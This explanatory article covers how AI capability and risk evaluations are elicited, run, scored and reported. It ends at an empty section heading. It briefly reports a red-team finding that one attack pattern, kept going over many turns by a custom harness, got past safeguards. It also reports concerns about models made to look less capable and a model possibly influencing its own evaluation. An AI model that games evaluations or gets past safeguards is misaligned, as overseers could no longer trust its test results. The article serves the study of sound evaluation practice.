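# Standardised elicitation protocols for reporting AI capability and risk evaluation results

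## What an evaluation score depends on

An AI evaluation tests a model on a set of tasks and scores the results according to a rule. Most of the models evaluated are large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code and commands for other software. Developers publish evaluation scores when they release a model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, note that developers and regulators use evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while organisations that adopt AI use them to judge whether it can automate particular work.

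A model's evaluation score depends not only on the model but also on the instructions it received, the tools and computing power it could use, and the tester's definition of success. *Elicitation* means drawing out what a trained model can do. An *elicitation protocol* is a written procedure, fixed in advance, for eliciting a model's abilities and scoring the results. A standardised protocol is one that the tester applies to every model under comparison. Such protocols are still new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide that the US standards agency NIST opened for comment in January 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

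### One coding task from start to score

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark (a fixed, reusable set of test tasks) made of 500 real problems from twelve open-source Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes one of them, a bug in the mathematics library sympy. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer could fix it in under 15 minutes, and the fix the project's maintainers accepted changed five lines of code. The model under test receives the project's code from before the fix and the text of the bug report. The tester withholds the human fix and two groups of tests: those that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and those that already passed and should still pass.

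Whoever runs the test decides everything else. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page documenting the research group's own runs, gives enough detail to follow the task most of the way through.

The tester first chooses a model version, and a product name may not be enough to identify it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so the two can score differently on the same test. When several companies host the same model, the score can also depend on the host, because hosts may allow different lengths of text or run the model at lower numerical precision.

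The score also depends on the prompt. Epoch AI's prompt contains the bug report, information about the code repository, the list of tools and the computing budget. It also tells the model not to change the project's tests, because the hidden tests call parts of the code by name, and a model that renamed a function while tidying up could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

A language model only produces text, so it needs surrounding software to act on that text. This software, the *harness*, which many sources call a scaffold, supplies prompts and tools, and sometimes memory and retries. Epoch AI's usual harness is a simple loop in which the model reasons and requests an action, and the harness carries it out and returns the output with a reminder of the remaining budget. The tools are a command line, a file editor and a tool for applying patches to files. Epoch AI chose the editor and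 the patch tool because they follow formats associated with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. On the sympy bug, a model might search for the faulty function, open the file, change a few lines and run code to check the result.

The tester also sets how the model generates text. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from candidates weighted by probability. The *temperature* setting controls how readily it picks less likely candidates, while top_p and top_k exclude the unlikely ones. A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical runs, because the way a provider batches requests can still change the output. Many recent models also have a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. More effort generally improves results but costs more.

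A score also depends on the token limit. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of new reading and writing per task, including reasoning, and 20 million tokens of cached reading, which is text the model has already processed and the provider has stored. The cached allowance has to be much larger because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. If each of *T* turns adds *n* tokens, the model reads roughly *nT*²/2 tokens. A run of 100 turns at 2,000 tokens each therefore contains 200,000 tokens of new text but about 10 million tokens of reading. A model that exceeds either limit has to submit its work as it stands. Tokens are one part of the *inference budget*, which also covers the turns, attempts, time and money a model may use on a task.

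All this happens inside an execution environment, here a bare Linux system in a container that isolates it from the rest of the machine. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the part of the project's history that follows the bug report, because that part contains the human solution. It also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its computers.

When the model submits its changes, the tester runs the two groups of hidden tests. Whether the model worked for minutes or hours, its repair scores one if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others, and zero otherwise, even if it is nearly correct.

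One attempt may succeed where the next fails, so testers often run several and then have to decide how to combine them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains two common measures besides the plain average. The measure pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

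pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*  and  pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

If a model has a 75% chance of solving a task on each of three independent attempts (*p* = 0.75), its average success rate is 75%. The same model has a pass@3 (at least one success) of about 98% and a pass^3 (three successes) of about 42%. The percentage on the chart is the average over all tasks, of which there are 484 in Epoch AI's case.

### Which of these choices are elicitation

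The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guide *Best Practice* (2026) defines capability elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, so as to measure them at a level relevant to the purpose of the test. That level need not be the highest the model can reach. Measuring how a model performs in ordinary office use, for example, also requires proper elicitation.

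Elicitation techniques range from simple to elaborate. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, lists several: prompting the model to break a problem into parts, giving it access to outside tools, generating several candidate answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another's work. Elicitation can also include further training. METR, a non-profit that tests how well models act on their own, asked in early guidelines from March 2024 for at least basic additional training in following instructions and using tools.

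The International Network distinguishes between generating outputs and evaluating them. The prompt, harness, tools, sampling settings, reasoning effort and token limit belong to elicitation because they affect what the model produces. The scoring rule and the method of averaging are applied afterwards, so they aren't part of elicitation, but they are part of the protocol because changing either one changes the score. The model version is what is being tested.

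Two items on the list are hard to sort. Repeated attempts are elicitation when the model or the harness selects the best one, but ordinary statistics when the tester repeats a run to average out chance. The execution environment is mostly a condition of the test, but a tester who allows internet access or adds memory also gives the model more resources.

*Under-elicitation* occurs when an evaluation's set-up leaves a model scoring below what it could achieve with reasonable effort. For example, a token limit might end the run just before the model finishes a repair task.

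### Question-and-answer tests and agentic tests

Much of the list above hardly matters for older, simpler tests such as GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. As Epoch AI explains in its newsletter, a tester needs little more than the question, its four options and a template of instructions around them. The model replies once, and a short program extracts the letter of its answer. Testers still differ in small ways. Four public versions of the test use differently worded templates, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

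In an agentic test, such as the sympy repair, the model works through many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a shift from chatbot-style questioning to tests of this kind and argues that the harness now deserves as much explanation as the score. On a long task, for example, a command may fail at step 12, and one harness will retry it while another ends the run. By step 80, the conversation may be longer than the model can take in, and the harness either condenses the earlier part or drops it. The same model may therefore complete the task under one harness and never complete it under another. Mistakes also accumulate, because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

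Scoring an agent also requires more judgement than scoring a multiple-choice answer, which either matches the key or does not. The tester must decide whether to grade the final state, the steps taken or both. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a successful flight booking, where the test is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone makes up to a 15% difference to Kimi K2 Thinking's score on SWE-bench Verified.

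### Capability evaluations and risk evaluations

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, such as repair code, solve a physics problem or fill in a spreadsheet. A *risk evaluation* tests whether a model has abilities that could cause serious harm, and its result informs a decision about safeguards or release. The tasks can overlap. For example, both kinds of evaluation might test whether a model can find flaws in software, since that ability is useful to security teams but dangerous if criminals use it. The two kinds differ mainly in how people use the result.

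According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers have published safety frameworks that set out when they will run risk evaluations and how the results will affect development and deployment. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, concerns whether a model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic reports its findings on that question in a different chapter of its system card from the results on coding and mathematics.

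The purpose of an evaluation affects how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities. A coding benchmark that underrates a model may lead a customer to buy the wrong product, but a risk evaluation that underrates it may lead the developer to release something dangerous without adequate safeguards. The AI Security Institute warns that skilled or malicious users may later unlock abilities that testers missed. Safeguards can also lower a score, because a model that refuses a dangerous task scores poorly whether or not it could have done it. Testers who want to measure the underlying ability often use a version with safeguards relaxed or removed.

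Developers run both kinds of test on their own models. For example, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its system card in-house. *Independent evaluators* are organisations other than the developer. They include government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, non-profits such as METR, and private firms.

Developers publish evaluation results in *system cards*, reports that accompany a model and cover its tests and safeguards. Government institutes and non-profits write reports on individual models. Benchmark teams and testing firms keep leaderboards and web pages, some of which list settings next to scores. For example, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the default temperature, a maximum output of 128,000 tokens and "max" effort.

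### Two figures and two separate questions

A *developer-reported score* is one that the model's developer publishes, usually from tests run under settings it chose. Unless otherwise noted, the scores for Anthropic's own models in its September 2026 system card are averages over five trials at maximum effort with default sampling settings. Anthropic generally took the scores for competitors' models from their developers' publications or from public leaderboards.

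A *standardised score* comes from applying the same protocol to every model compared, whoever runs it. For example, SWE-bench's "bash only" leaderboard runs every model in the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, to compare the models themselves. Its full leaderboard accepts systems of every design, from simple loops to set-ups that make several attempts and review them.

Who ran a test and which settings they used are separate questions. Developers often report results from generous settings, and independent evaluators often use the same settings for every model, but other combinations also occur.

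| Result | Who ran it | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude models, in the system card | Anthropic | Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product |
| FrontierSWE v2, in the same system card | Proximal, the benchmark's maker | Proximal's harness for every model |
| CursorBench 3.2.0, in the same system card | Cursor, maker of a coding tool | The harness in Cursor's product |
| SWE-bench Verified, "bash only" board | SWE-bench | mini-SWE-agent for every model |
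| SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI's runs | Epoch AI | A simple loop by default; Claude Code or Codex for some entries |

The FrontierSWE result is both developer-reported and standardised. It appears in a developer's own report, but an outside company produced it with one harness, maximum effort and five trials per task for every model. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a command line, has a public leaderboard that lists models running in their own developers' software. Claude models run in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Epoch AI, an independent tester, also uses a developer's harness for some of its runs.

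## What standardised elicitation protocols prescribe

People describe two kinds of protocol as standardised. One gives every model the same prompt, harness and inference budget. The other gives every model the same amount of tuning, under the same rules, and lets the final settings differ to suit each model. The choice between them can change how models rank.

### Fixed settings and fixed procedure

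Under fixed settings, the tester chooses the prompt, tools, sampling settings and budget once and uses them for every model. SWE-bench's "bash only" leaderboard does this, so better software cannot explain why one model outscores another there. The chosen settings still suit some models better than others. A model trained to edit files through one kind of tool may make formatting errors with another. Epoch AI's harness includes editing tools in formats associated with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which probably helps those models more than others.

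Under a fixed procedure, the tester standardises the search for good settings. The rules set which test items the tester may tune on, what they may change, how many rounds of changes each model gets and when to stop. The prompt, and perhaps the harness, may then differ from model to model, while the tasks and the scoring stay the same. Even under the same rules, the search can go better for some models than for others. For example, a tester who has worked with one company's models for a year will probably find a good prompt for them sooner.

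A protocol can fix the settings, so that every model is tested under the same ones, or fix the procedure, so that the same search produces settings for each model. Suppose model A scores 60% in a plain harness and 62% after tuning, while model B scores 52% and 66%. A leads by 8 percentage points under fixed settings, and B leads by 4 under a fixed procedure. Both results are correct, so the better choice depends on whether a customer plans to use the plain harness, which favours A, or is willing to adapt it, which favours B.

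### The International Network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its best-practice guide in July 2026, mainly for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. The guide prescribes the scoring and much of the procedure but leaves most settings open.

Evaluators first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. They then pick a benchmark of suitable difficulty. If all the leading models score near the maximum on a test, for instance, it can no longer show which is more capable.

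The Network's distinction between generating and grading outputs determines what evaluators hold constant. They should always use the same criteria and the same graders for every model, because if two models have different graders, the whole gap between their scores may come from the grading. How uniform the generation should be depends on the question. Evaluators should hold prompts and settings constant when testing whether a particular prompt works better for a particular model, but not when measuring what a model is capable of, because a prompt that suits the model badly gives little evidence of that.

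Tuning comes next. Evaluators adjust the prompt, the formatting or the reasoning effort, look at the results and adjust again. The Network warns that testers often tune on the same items they later report, and counts this among the most consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy is to divide the benchmark into three sets with no items in common:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers;
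- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the tester leaves alone until tuning is over and which alone produces the reported score.

Evaluators should also log every iteration, including the settings they discarded, and note what they changed, why, and how this affected the results. The log lets a reader judge whether the final set-up was a fair test. Without it, two models' scores would look equally standardised even if the tester had tried forty prompts on one and three on the other.

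The Network asks evaluators to document and explain their inference settings, but prescribes hardly any values. Evaluators should justify their temperature and related settings, report the reasoning effort next to the result, and name the company that served the model. They should also state whether safeguards were on or off and describe any attempt to get around them. Two evaluators could therefore follow the guide and publish different scores for the same model, though readers could see where their settings differed.

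Evaluators should run several trials of each item, as many as the budget allows, and should combine the results in a way that fits the purpose of the evaluation. Before the full run, they do small runs to catch bugs, and they label each log so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for the final test. Afterwards they read transcripts, especially those of failed runs, to look for refusals, misread instructions and cheating.

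A hosting company can serve a model in a degraded state, for example at lower numerical precision. The Network suggests catching this by comparing results on the exploratory set with the developer's published score. This check looks too weak because the exploratory set has only four items, so a single pass can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. It would reveal a model that cannot answer at all, but not one whose score has dropped by ten points. The tuning set would work much better for this comparison.

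The guide also excludes agentic evaluations. The Network says that many of the guide's practices apply to them, but that harness design, test environment isolation and agent reliability need separate treatment, and it refers readers to other sources, including NIST and METR. The guide therefore offers the least help with the evaluations where set-up matters most. Tuning also takes far more tokens for agents. At Epoch AI's limit of 2 million new tokens per task, ten rounds of tuning on 147 tasks could use almost 3 billion tokens.

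### What the split costs in precision

Take a benchmark of 200 items. An evaluator sets aside 4 for exploration and divides the other 196 three to one, which gives 147 for tuning and 49 for the reported score. With one trial per item, a success rate *p* measured on *n* items has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the model succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 7 points on 49 items and 3.5 on all 200. The 95% interval around the score runs from roughly 36% to 64% on 49 items and from 43% to 57% on 200. If the errors in two models' scores are independent, a gap between the scores of less than about 20 points on 49 items could be chance, compared with about 10 points on 200. Giving both models the same items usually narrows these margins somewhat.

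In return, the split protects the evaluator against overfitting. If a different tester skips the split, tries 20 prompts on all 200 items and reports the best result, the score will probably be too high. If every prompt has a true success rate of 50% and chance affects each prompt's score independently, the best of the 20 scores will be on average about 1.9 standard errors above the true value, or about 57%. In practice, different prompts tend to succeed and fail on many of the same items, which makes the inflation smaller, but the bias is still upward and grows with the number of prompts tried. Readers can't correct for it if the tester doesn't mention the discarded prompts, whereas they can allow for a wide interval printed beside a score.

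The Network calls these proportions a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items available for tuning is usually what matters. On a benchmark of 2,000 items, tuning on 147 still leaves 1,849 to report, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. With only 200 items, reversing the split (49 for tuning, 147 reported) lowers the standard error to about 4 points but makes the choice between prompts more error-prone.

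Repeated trials recover some of the lost precision, though how much depends on the model. Let *B* be the variance in success rates between items and *W* the average variance between attempts at the same item. With *k* trials per item,

SE² = (*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*.

If the model has a 50% chance of solving each of the 49 items, running five trials per item reduces the standard error from 7 points to about 3. If the model always solves half of the items and always fails the other half, the standard error stays at 7 points, because the only uncertainty is about which items were included in the set. Real models fall between these two cases.

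### NIST, the AI Security Institute and METR

The Network based its guide largely on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance that covers AI agents as well as plain language models. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have finalised it. The Network still cited the initial public draft in July, and in November the NIST centre responsible moved on to opening comments on a different document. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on measuring uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they could do without it, with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term now also in the centre's name, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

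*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton researchers, says the draft names four principles for designing a protocol: comparability, external validity (resemblance to real use), cost control and performance optimisation. The Network kept the first three as principles and turned performance optimisation into its chapter on elicitation. The four sometimes conflict, since tuning a prompt for one model improves performance but costs money and makes comparison harder.

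The two documents agree on most points, but this is weaker evidence than if they had been developed independently. The NIST centre hosted Network members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations, and NIST (2026) said the preliminary consensus from that meeting reflected many of the centre's own efforts, including the draft.

Above all, the Princeton researchers ask NIST to treat reliability as a theme of the whole document. They define a reliable agent as one that behaves consistently, copes with changed conditions, can tell when it is likely to fail and avoids severe failures. The draft presents the number of trials per item mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers want several runs to be a basic requirement. They used five per task in their own study of 14 models. Two agents may both succeed 70% of the time, they point out, while one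 always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. Only the first agent's weak spots can be found and worked around, and a single run does not distinguish the two agents. This is a good argument for anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent, but it has less force in a risk evaluation, where one success in ten at a dangerous task may already be too many.

The AI Security Institute wrote its checklist for its own staff, to make elicitation experiments comparable across teams. Researchers using it establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep tuning data separate from test data. They report both positive and negative results, so that colleagues do not repeat failed ideas. They also look for egregious failures and fix them, and try available prompting techniques until no promising ones remain. The institute acknowledges that the more creative parts of the work are hard to codify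 and treats its advice on them as evolving norms. It also considers who might misuse a model. Malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, so a set-up that represents a lone amateur would understate what the same model could do for a well-funded group.

METR's guidelines of March 2024 were an early attempt at a full procedure. Their goal was a score that represented what someone could get out of a model with a plausible amount of further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of it. METR proposed tuning on a development set of tasks, running the model on a separate test set, and sorting the failures into three groups.

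Spurious failures have an easy, general fix. For example, the harness cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds or submits an answer without checking it when most of its budget is left. METR let evaluators repair these failures even on the test set, by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, patching the run and continuing, or counting the run as a success. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators were expected to try in good faith to reduce them on the development set, but any that occurred in the test counted against the model. Trade-offs are failures where a fix for one task causes problems on another. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to check less would hurt its performance elsewhere. Evaluators could treat trade-offs as either spurious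 or real, provided they decided before the test.

The Network's rule that nobody touches the evaluation set until the end is much stricter than METR's approach, which lets testers turn failures into successes after seeing them. METR was concerned about understated capabilities, though its approach would be indefensible for promoting a model. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to make it look less capable of dangerous things, and outside evaluators might worry that someone had adjusted it to fail the particular tasks on the test. METR therefore ruled that evaluators must not use their discretion over excluded or repeated runs to lower the total, and it treated a marked drop after such changes as evidence of gaming. A third party could read the transcripts and check that the evaluators had classified each remaining failure correctly.

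The weak point is deciding which failures are spurious. METR suggested treating a failure caused by the model's habits as spurious if an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, and if it recurs in the same direction. This test still leaves much to judgement. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

### OpenAI's three claims

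In May 2026, OpenAI set out three claims that an evaluation might support and the set-up each one needs, rather than recommending a single procedure.

| Claim | Set-up | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: a system can do tasks of a certain type | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The set-up, the effort and cost, and why the set-up is a fair proxy for the capability |
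| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand | The shared conditions, token efficiency or cost, and known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: a system's protections withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack for a given type of adversary | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy, its harness and its budget |

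The scheme is useful because the same score can support one of these claims but not another. For example, if one model scores 40% in a plain shared harness and a rival scores 30%, that may be sound evidence that the first model outperforms the second, but it is poor evidence that the first model cannot do the remaining 60% of the tasks.

For strong elicitation, OpenAI also says that if the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the evaluator should report it as performance under that budget, or as a lower bound, and not as the model's ceiling. Where a user can try repeatedly and recognise success, the report should also consider the expected cost of one success. If attempts are independent, and each costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, that cost is *c*/*p*. For example, a model that succeeds once in twenty tries at $20 each has a success rate of only 5%, but the expected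 cost of one success is $400.

Tests of safeguards need a budget matched to the attacker. Testing with only a few simple prompts may make protections look stronger than they are, while an unlimited budget can exaggerate the danger from ordinary misuse. OpenAI cites the AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.5, in which expert testers found a single attack pattern that worked across all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. The testers then built a custom harness that preserved the pattern over many turns. A test without such a harness could have supported only a claim about resistance to simpler prompting.

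### Can one shared harness be fair?

OpenAI argues that a standardised harness can understate a model's capability if the harness lacks a feature the model depends on. Its example is GPT-5.5, which performed better on long cybersecurity exercises when the harness condensed earlier context. The argument is hard to dispute as a point about capability. Barring shortcuts and leaked answers, a success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the harness limited its performance, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

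The objection to tuning the set-up separately for each model is that it makes scores incomparable. If model A runs in one harness and model B in another, the gap between their scores reflects differences in the harnesses and in the effort and skill spent on each, as well as differences between the models. OpenAI largely accepts this. It recommends labelling such results as comparisons between systems, and it cites METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete as a case where a fixed set-up is appropriate. METR uses a small set of reusable harnesses for all the estimates it reports together, and it re-evaluated models under the new set-up when it changed its testing software.

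So the disagreement is mostly about which claim a tester wants to make. OpenAI's argument should prevail in a risk evaluation, where an underestimate can lead to the release of a dangerous model, but it does not justify including individually tuned scores in a ranking.

A reasonable compromise for rankings is to run every model in the same set of, say, three harnesses and take each model's best result. But picking the best of three results is a form of tuning and inflates scores, just as picking the best of twenty prompts does, so the tester should choose the harness on tuning items and report the score on others. The choice of harnesses also needs scrutiny, because a harness made by one competitor may suit that competitor's models best even if every model runs in it. OpenAI, for example, suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for coding tests, and separately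 asks evaluators of its models to run a baseline in Codex.

Giving every model the same tuning procedure goes further towards fairness. A tester can easily allot each model the same number of rounds, tokens and working hours, but familiarity and outside help are harder to equalise. For instance, OpenAI now gives evaluators specific advice on getting the most out of its models. A tester who receives such advice from only one developer is not treating the models equally, even if they follow the written protocol.

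### Registering the plan in advance

Preregistration addresses selective reporting, such as running ten benchmarks and publishing the six that went well, or switching from the average to pass@5 after seeing both figures. The tester writes down the goals, methods and analysis before collecting results, so readers can later compare the report with the plan. A held-out evaluation set doesn't prevent selective reporting, though it does stop a tester from fitting the prompt to the reported items.

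*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a step-by-step protocol in which evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation, draw up a project plan and register that plan before going further. They may still depart from the plan, but they have to document and justify each change. A reporting standard such as STREAM, by contrast, covers what a developer discloses after the tests are over.

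Carro and colleagues compare AI developers with drug companies, which also profit from favourable results and which often buried or minimised evidence that a drug did not work. Most jurisdictions now require researchers to register the methods and analysis plans of clinical trials beforehand. The paper lists ways an AI developer could flatter its product, such as comparing it with rivals only where the comparison is favourable. It also notes that recent system cards from some of the largest developers contain very little about why the company chose the benchmarks it reported or whether it ran others. The cited evidence that registration reduces false positives comes from other sciences, so any similar effect on AI evaluations is still inferred by analogy.

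A tester can register an elicitation procedure in advance without knowing the final settings, such as which prompt will work. The plan can state how the items are split, how many rounds of tuning each model gets, which harnesses are eligible, when tuning stops, how the trials are combined and which kinds of failed run the tester may repeat. METR's allowance for spurious failures would be easier to trust under such a plan, since the evaluators would have defined which failures are repairable before seeing any.

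The Network also calls preregistration best practice. Under its definition, evaluators review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model for testing. An outside evaluator who receives a finished model can do this, but a developer has usually been testing the model throughout training and knows roughly how it will score on familiar benchmarks before anyone writes a plan. A developer's preregistration therefore offers the most protection on tests the company has not yet run.

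## What developers disclose about their own settings

Readers need to know the settings behind a developer's score to interpret it. Developers publish many of these settings in system cards and in appendices to launch announcements, but they often change the settings from one release to the next. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 coding problems described earlier, is a good example because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported scores on it for several models in a row.

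### SWE-bench Verified across releases

SWE-bench tests a harness and a model together, which Vals AI says is why developers report results using different methods. For an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic used a minimal harness that left as much control as possible to the model. It changed its set-up for nearly every later release.

| Release | Set-up behind the SWE-bench Verified score |
|---|---|
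| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 of the 500 tasks; command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | All 500 tasks; no planning tool; reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | All 500 tasks; reasoning off; average of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All 500 tasks; reasoning on, at maximum effort; average of 25 trials |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | Reasoning on, at maximum effort; average of 5 trials |

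OpenAI changed its settings less. From o3-mini onwards, it used 477 of the tasks. It averaged o3-mini's first-attempt success rate over four trials, and used the same method in every later release that described one, until it stopped using the benchmark. Google gave few details for Gemini 2.5 but published a separate methodology document with later models. Its Gemini 3 score is an average of ten trials, apparently on all 500 tasks, with a command line, a tool for file operations and a tool for submitting the answer.

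Developers left tasks out mainly for practical reasons. Epoch AI, which excludes 16 tasks from its own runs, found that some tests need network access and that some old versions of a project conflict with the software the task specifies. It says such exclusions are fairly common among developers, and that Anthropic later fixed the faulty tasks and ran the full set.

The missing tasks can shift a score by a few points at most. A model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75%. Its score on the full set of 500 would be 71.6% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 76.2% if it solved them all. The full score would probably be close to 75%, since tasks that fail to run on one company's computers are not necessarily harder than the others. Epoch AI expects its own exclusions to have a negligible effect. However, leading models often differ by only two or three points.

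More trials make an average more precise but do not systematically raise or lower it. For a model that solves about 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error from rerunning the same tasks is at most 0.8 percentage points with five trials and 0.4 with 25. The number of trials biases the average only if the developer chooses it after seeing the results.

Tools, prompts and reasoning settings can change the expected score. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on this test with reasoning off and 80.6% with a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens, a difference small enough to be chance. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 80.84%, and 81.4% when the prompt also told the model to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests before attempting a repair.

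The Opus 4.6 system card lists the two models side by side at 80.8% and 80.9%, with reasoning on for the new model and off for the old one. A fairer comparison uses the older model's score with reasoning, 80.6%, although the effort settings still differ. Neither comparison shows a clear difference between the models on this benchmark.

The same kind of change occurs on other tests. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, OpenAI reported a majority vote over 64 answers for o1 and over 8 answers for o3. In a majority vote, the model answers the same question many times and the tester marks only its most common answer. If the model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, a vote of 64 will almost always be right and a vote of 8 somewhat less often. For GPT-5, OpenAI apparently dropped the vote and gave the model tools. It warned in a footnote against directly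 comparing results obtained with and without tools.

### Headline tables and footnotes

Most readers see the launch announcement before the system card. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* presents the model as the best yet on SWE-bench Verified in a chart whose caption refers readers to an appendix for details of the harness. *Introducing Claude 4* likewise gives scores of 72.5% for Opus 4 and 72.7% for Sonnet 4 in the text and leaves the methodology to an appendix, which people omit when they quote the percentages.

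Anthropic's system cards contain much more, and some of the most useful details are in captions and footnotes. The summary table for Opus 4.6 lists 65.4% for that model and 64.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark. Claude ran in the Terminus-2 harness. A later chart's caption says that Anthropic reproduced the 64.7% for GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, but got only 57.5% in Terminus-2. Anthropic's lead is therefore 0.7 points if OpenAI's model runs in Codex CLI and 7.9 points if both models run in Terminus-2. Anthropic used the figure more favourable to OpenAI in the summary table, but someone who reads only that table would not know that the two models ran in different harnesses.

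Developers with several results for a benchmark also have to choose which one to put in the table. The default for Opus 4.5 was a 64,000-token reasoning budget, but the table shows the SWE-bench score without reasoning (80.9%, against 80.6% with it) and the Terminal-Bench score with a 128,000-token budget (59.3%, against 57.8% at the default). Anthropic used the higher score in both cases and disclosed the departures from the default in footnotes. It may have chosen the SWE-bench score for consistency, because it had run that benchmark without reasoning since Claude 4.

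With Opus 4.6, Anthropic kept to its default settings even where another setting scored higher. It left the 81.4% score from the modified prompt out of the summary table. On MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use, it listed 59.5% at maximum effort and disclosed in a footnote that the model scored 62.7% at the lower "high" setting. This makes scores easier to interpret, because readers know the developer did not pick the best setting for each test.

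Anthropic also disclosed that it replaced the original grading prompt for BrowseComp-Plus, which tests how well a model finds answers in a fixed collection of web documents, because that prompt had marked some correct answers wrong. It regraded GPT-5's existing answers with the new prompt, which raised GPT-5's score from 70.12% to 72.89%, the same as Opus 4.5's score in its best configuration. If GPT-5's answers had not been regraded, Opus 4.5 would have appeared almost three points ahead.

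System cards can contain mistakes about settings. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic first gave the limit for one evaluation as 1 million tokens, then corrected this to an unlimited token budget six days after publication. Anyone who tried to reproduce the result before the correction would have imposed a limit that Anthropic had not. Anthropic also revised the card for Claude Mythos Preview a day after publication, to distinguish its internal version of ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, from the public leaderboard of the same name.

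Tight schedules make such errors more likely. Testers finish their work in the last weeks before a launch, and if a technical fault spoils some trials, the company may report only the rest instead of rerunning the test. Anthropic acknowledged that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure and analyse the results. It pointed out that a model with harmful goals could influence the system meant to measure it, but judged this risk to be small in this case.

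Developers continued to make such changes in late 2026. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 sets the single default described earlier for the company's own models and notes exceptions. In the same month, OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) after releasing GPT-6 Astra. It added a note to the main text of the system card and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Readers comparing Astra with a later model can therefore check which version of a test each score comes from.

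In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI also disclosed a setting it did not test. It had not rerun its safety evaluations on the "pro" version of GPT-5, which used the same model with more computation running in parallel, because it considered the results for the ordinary version a strong proxy. This disclosure lets readers assess that judgement for themselves.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

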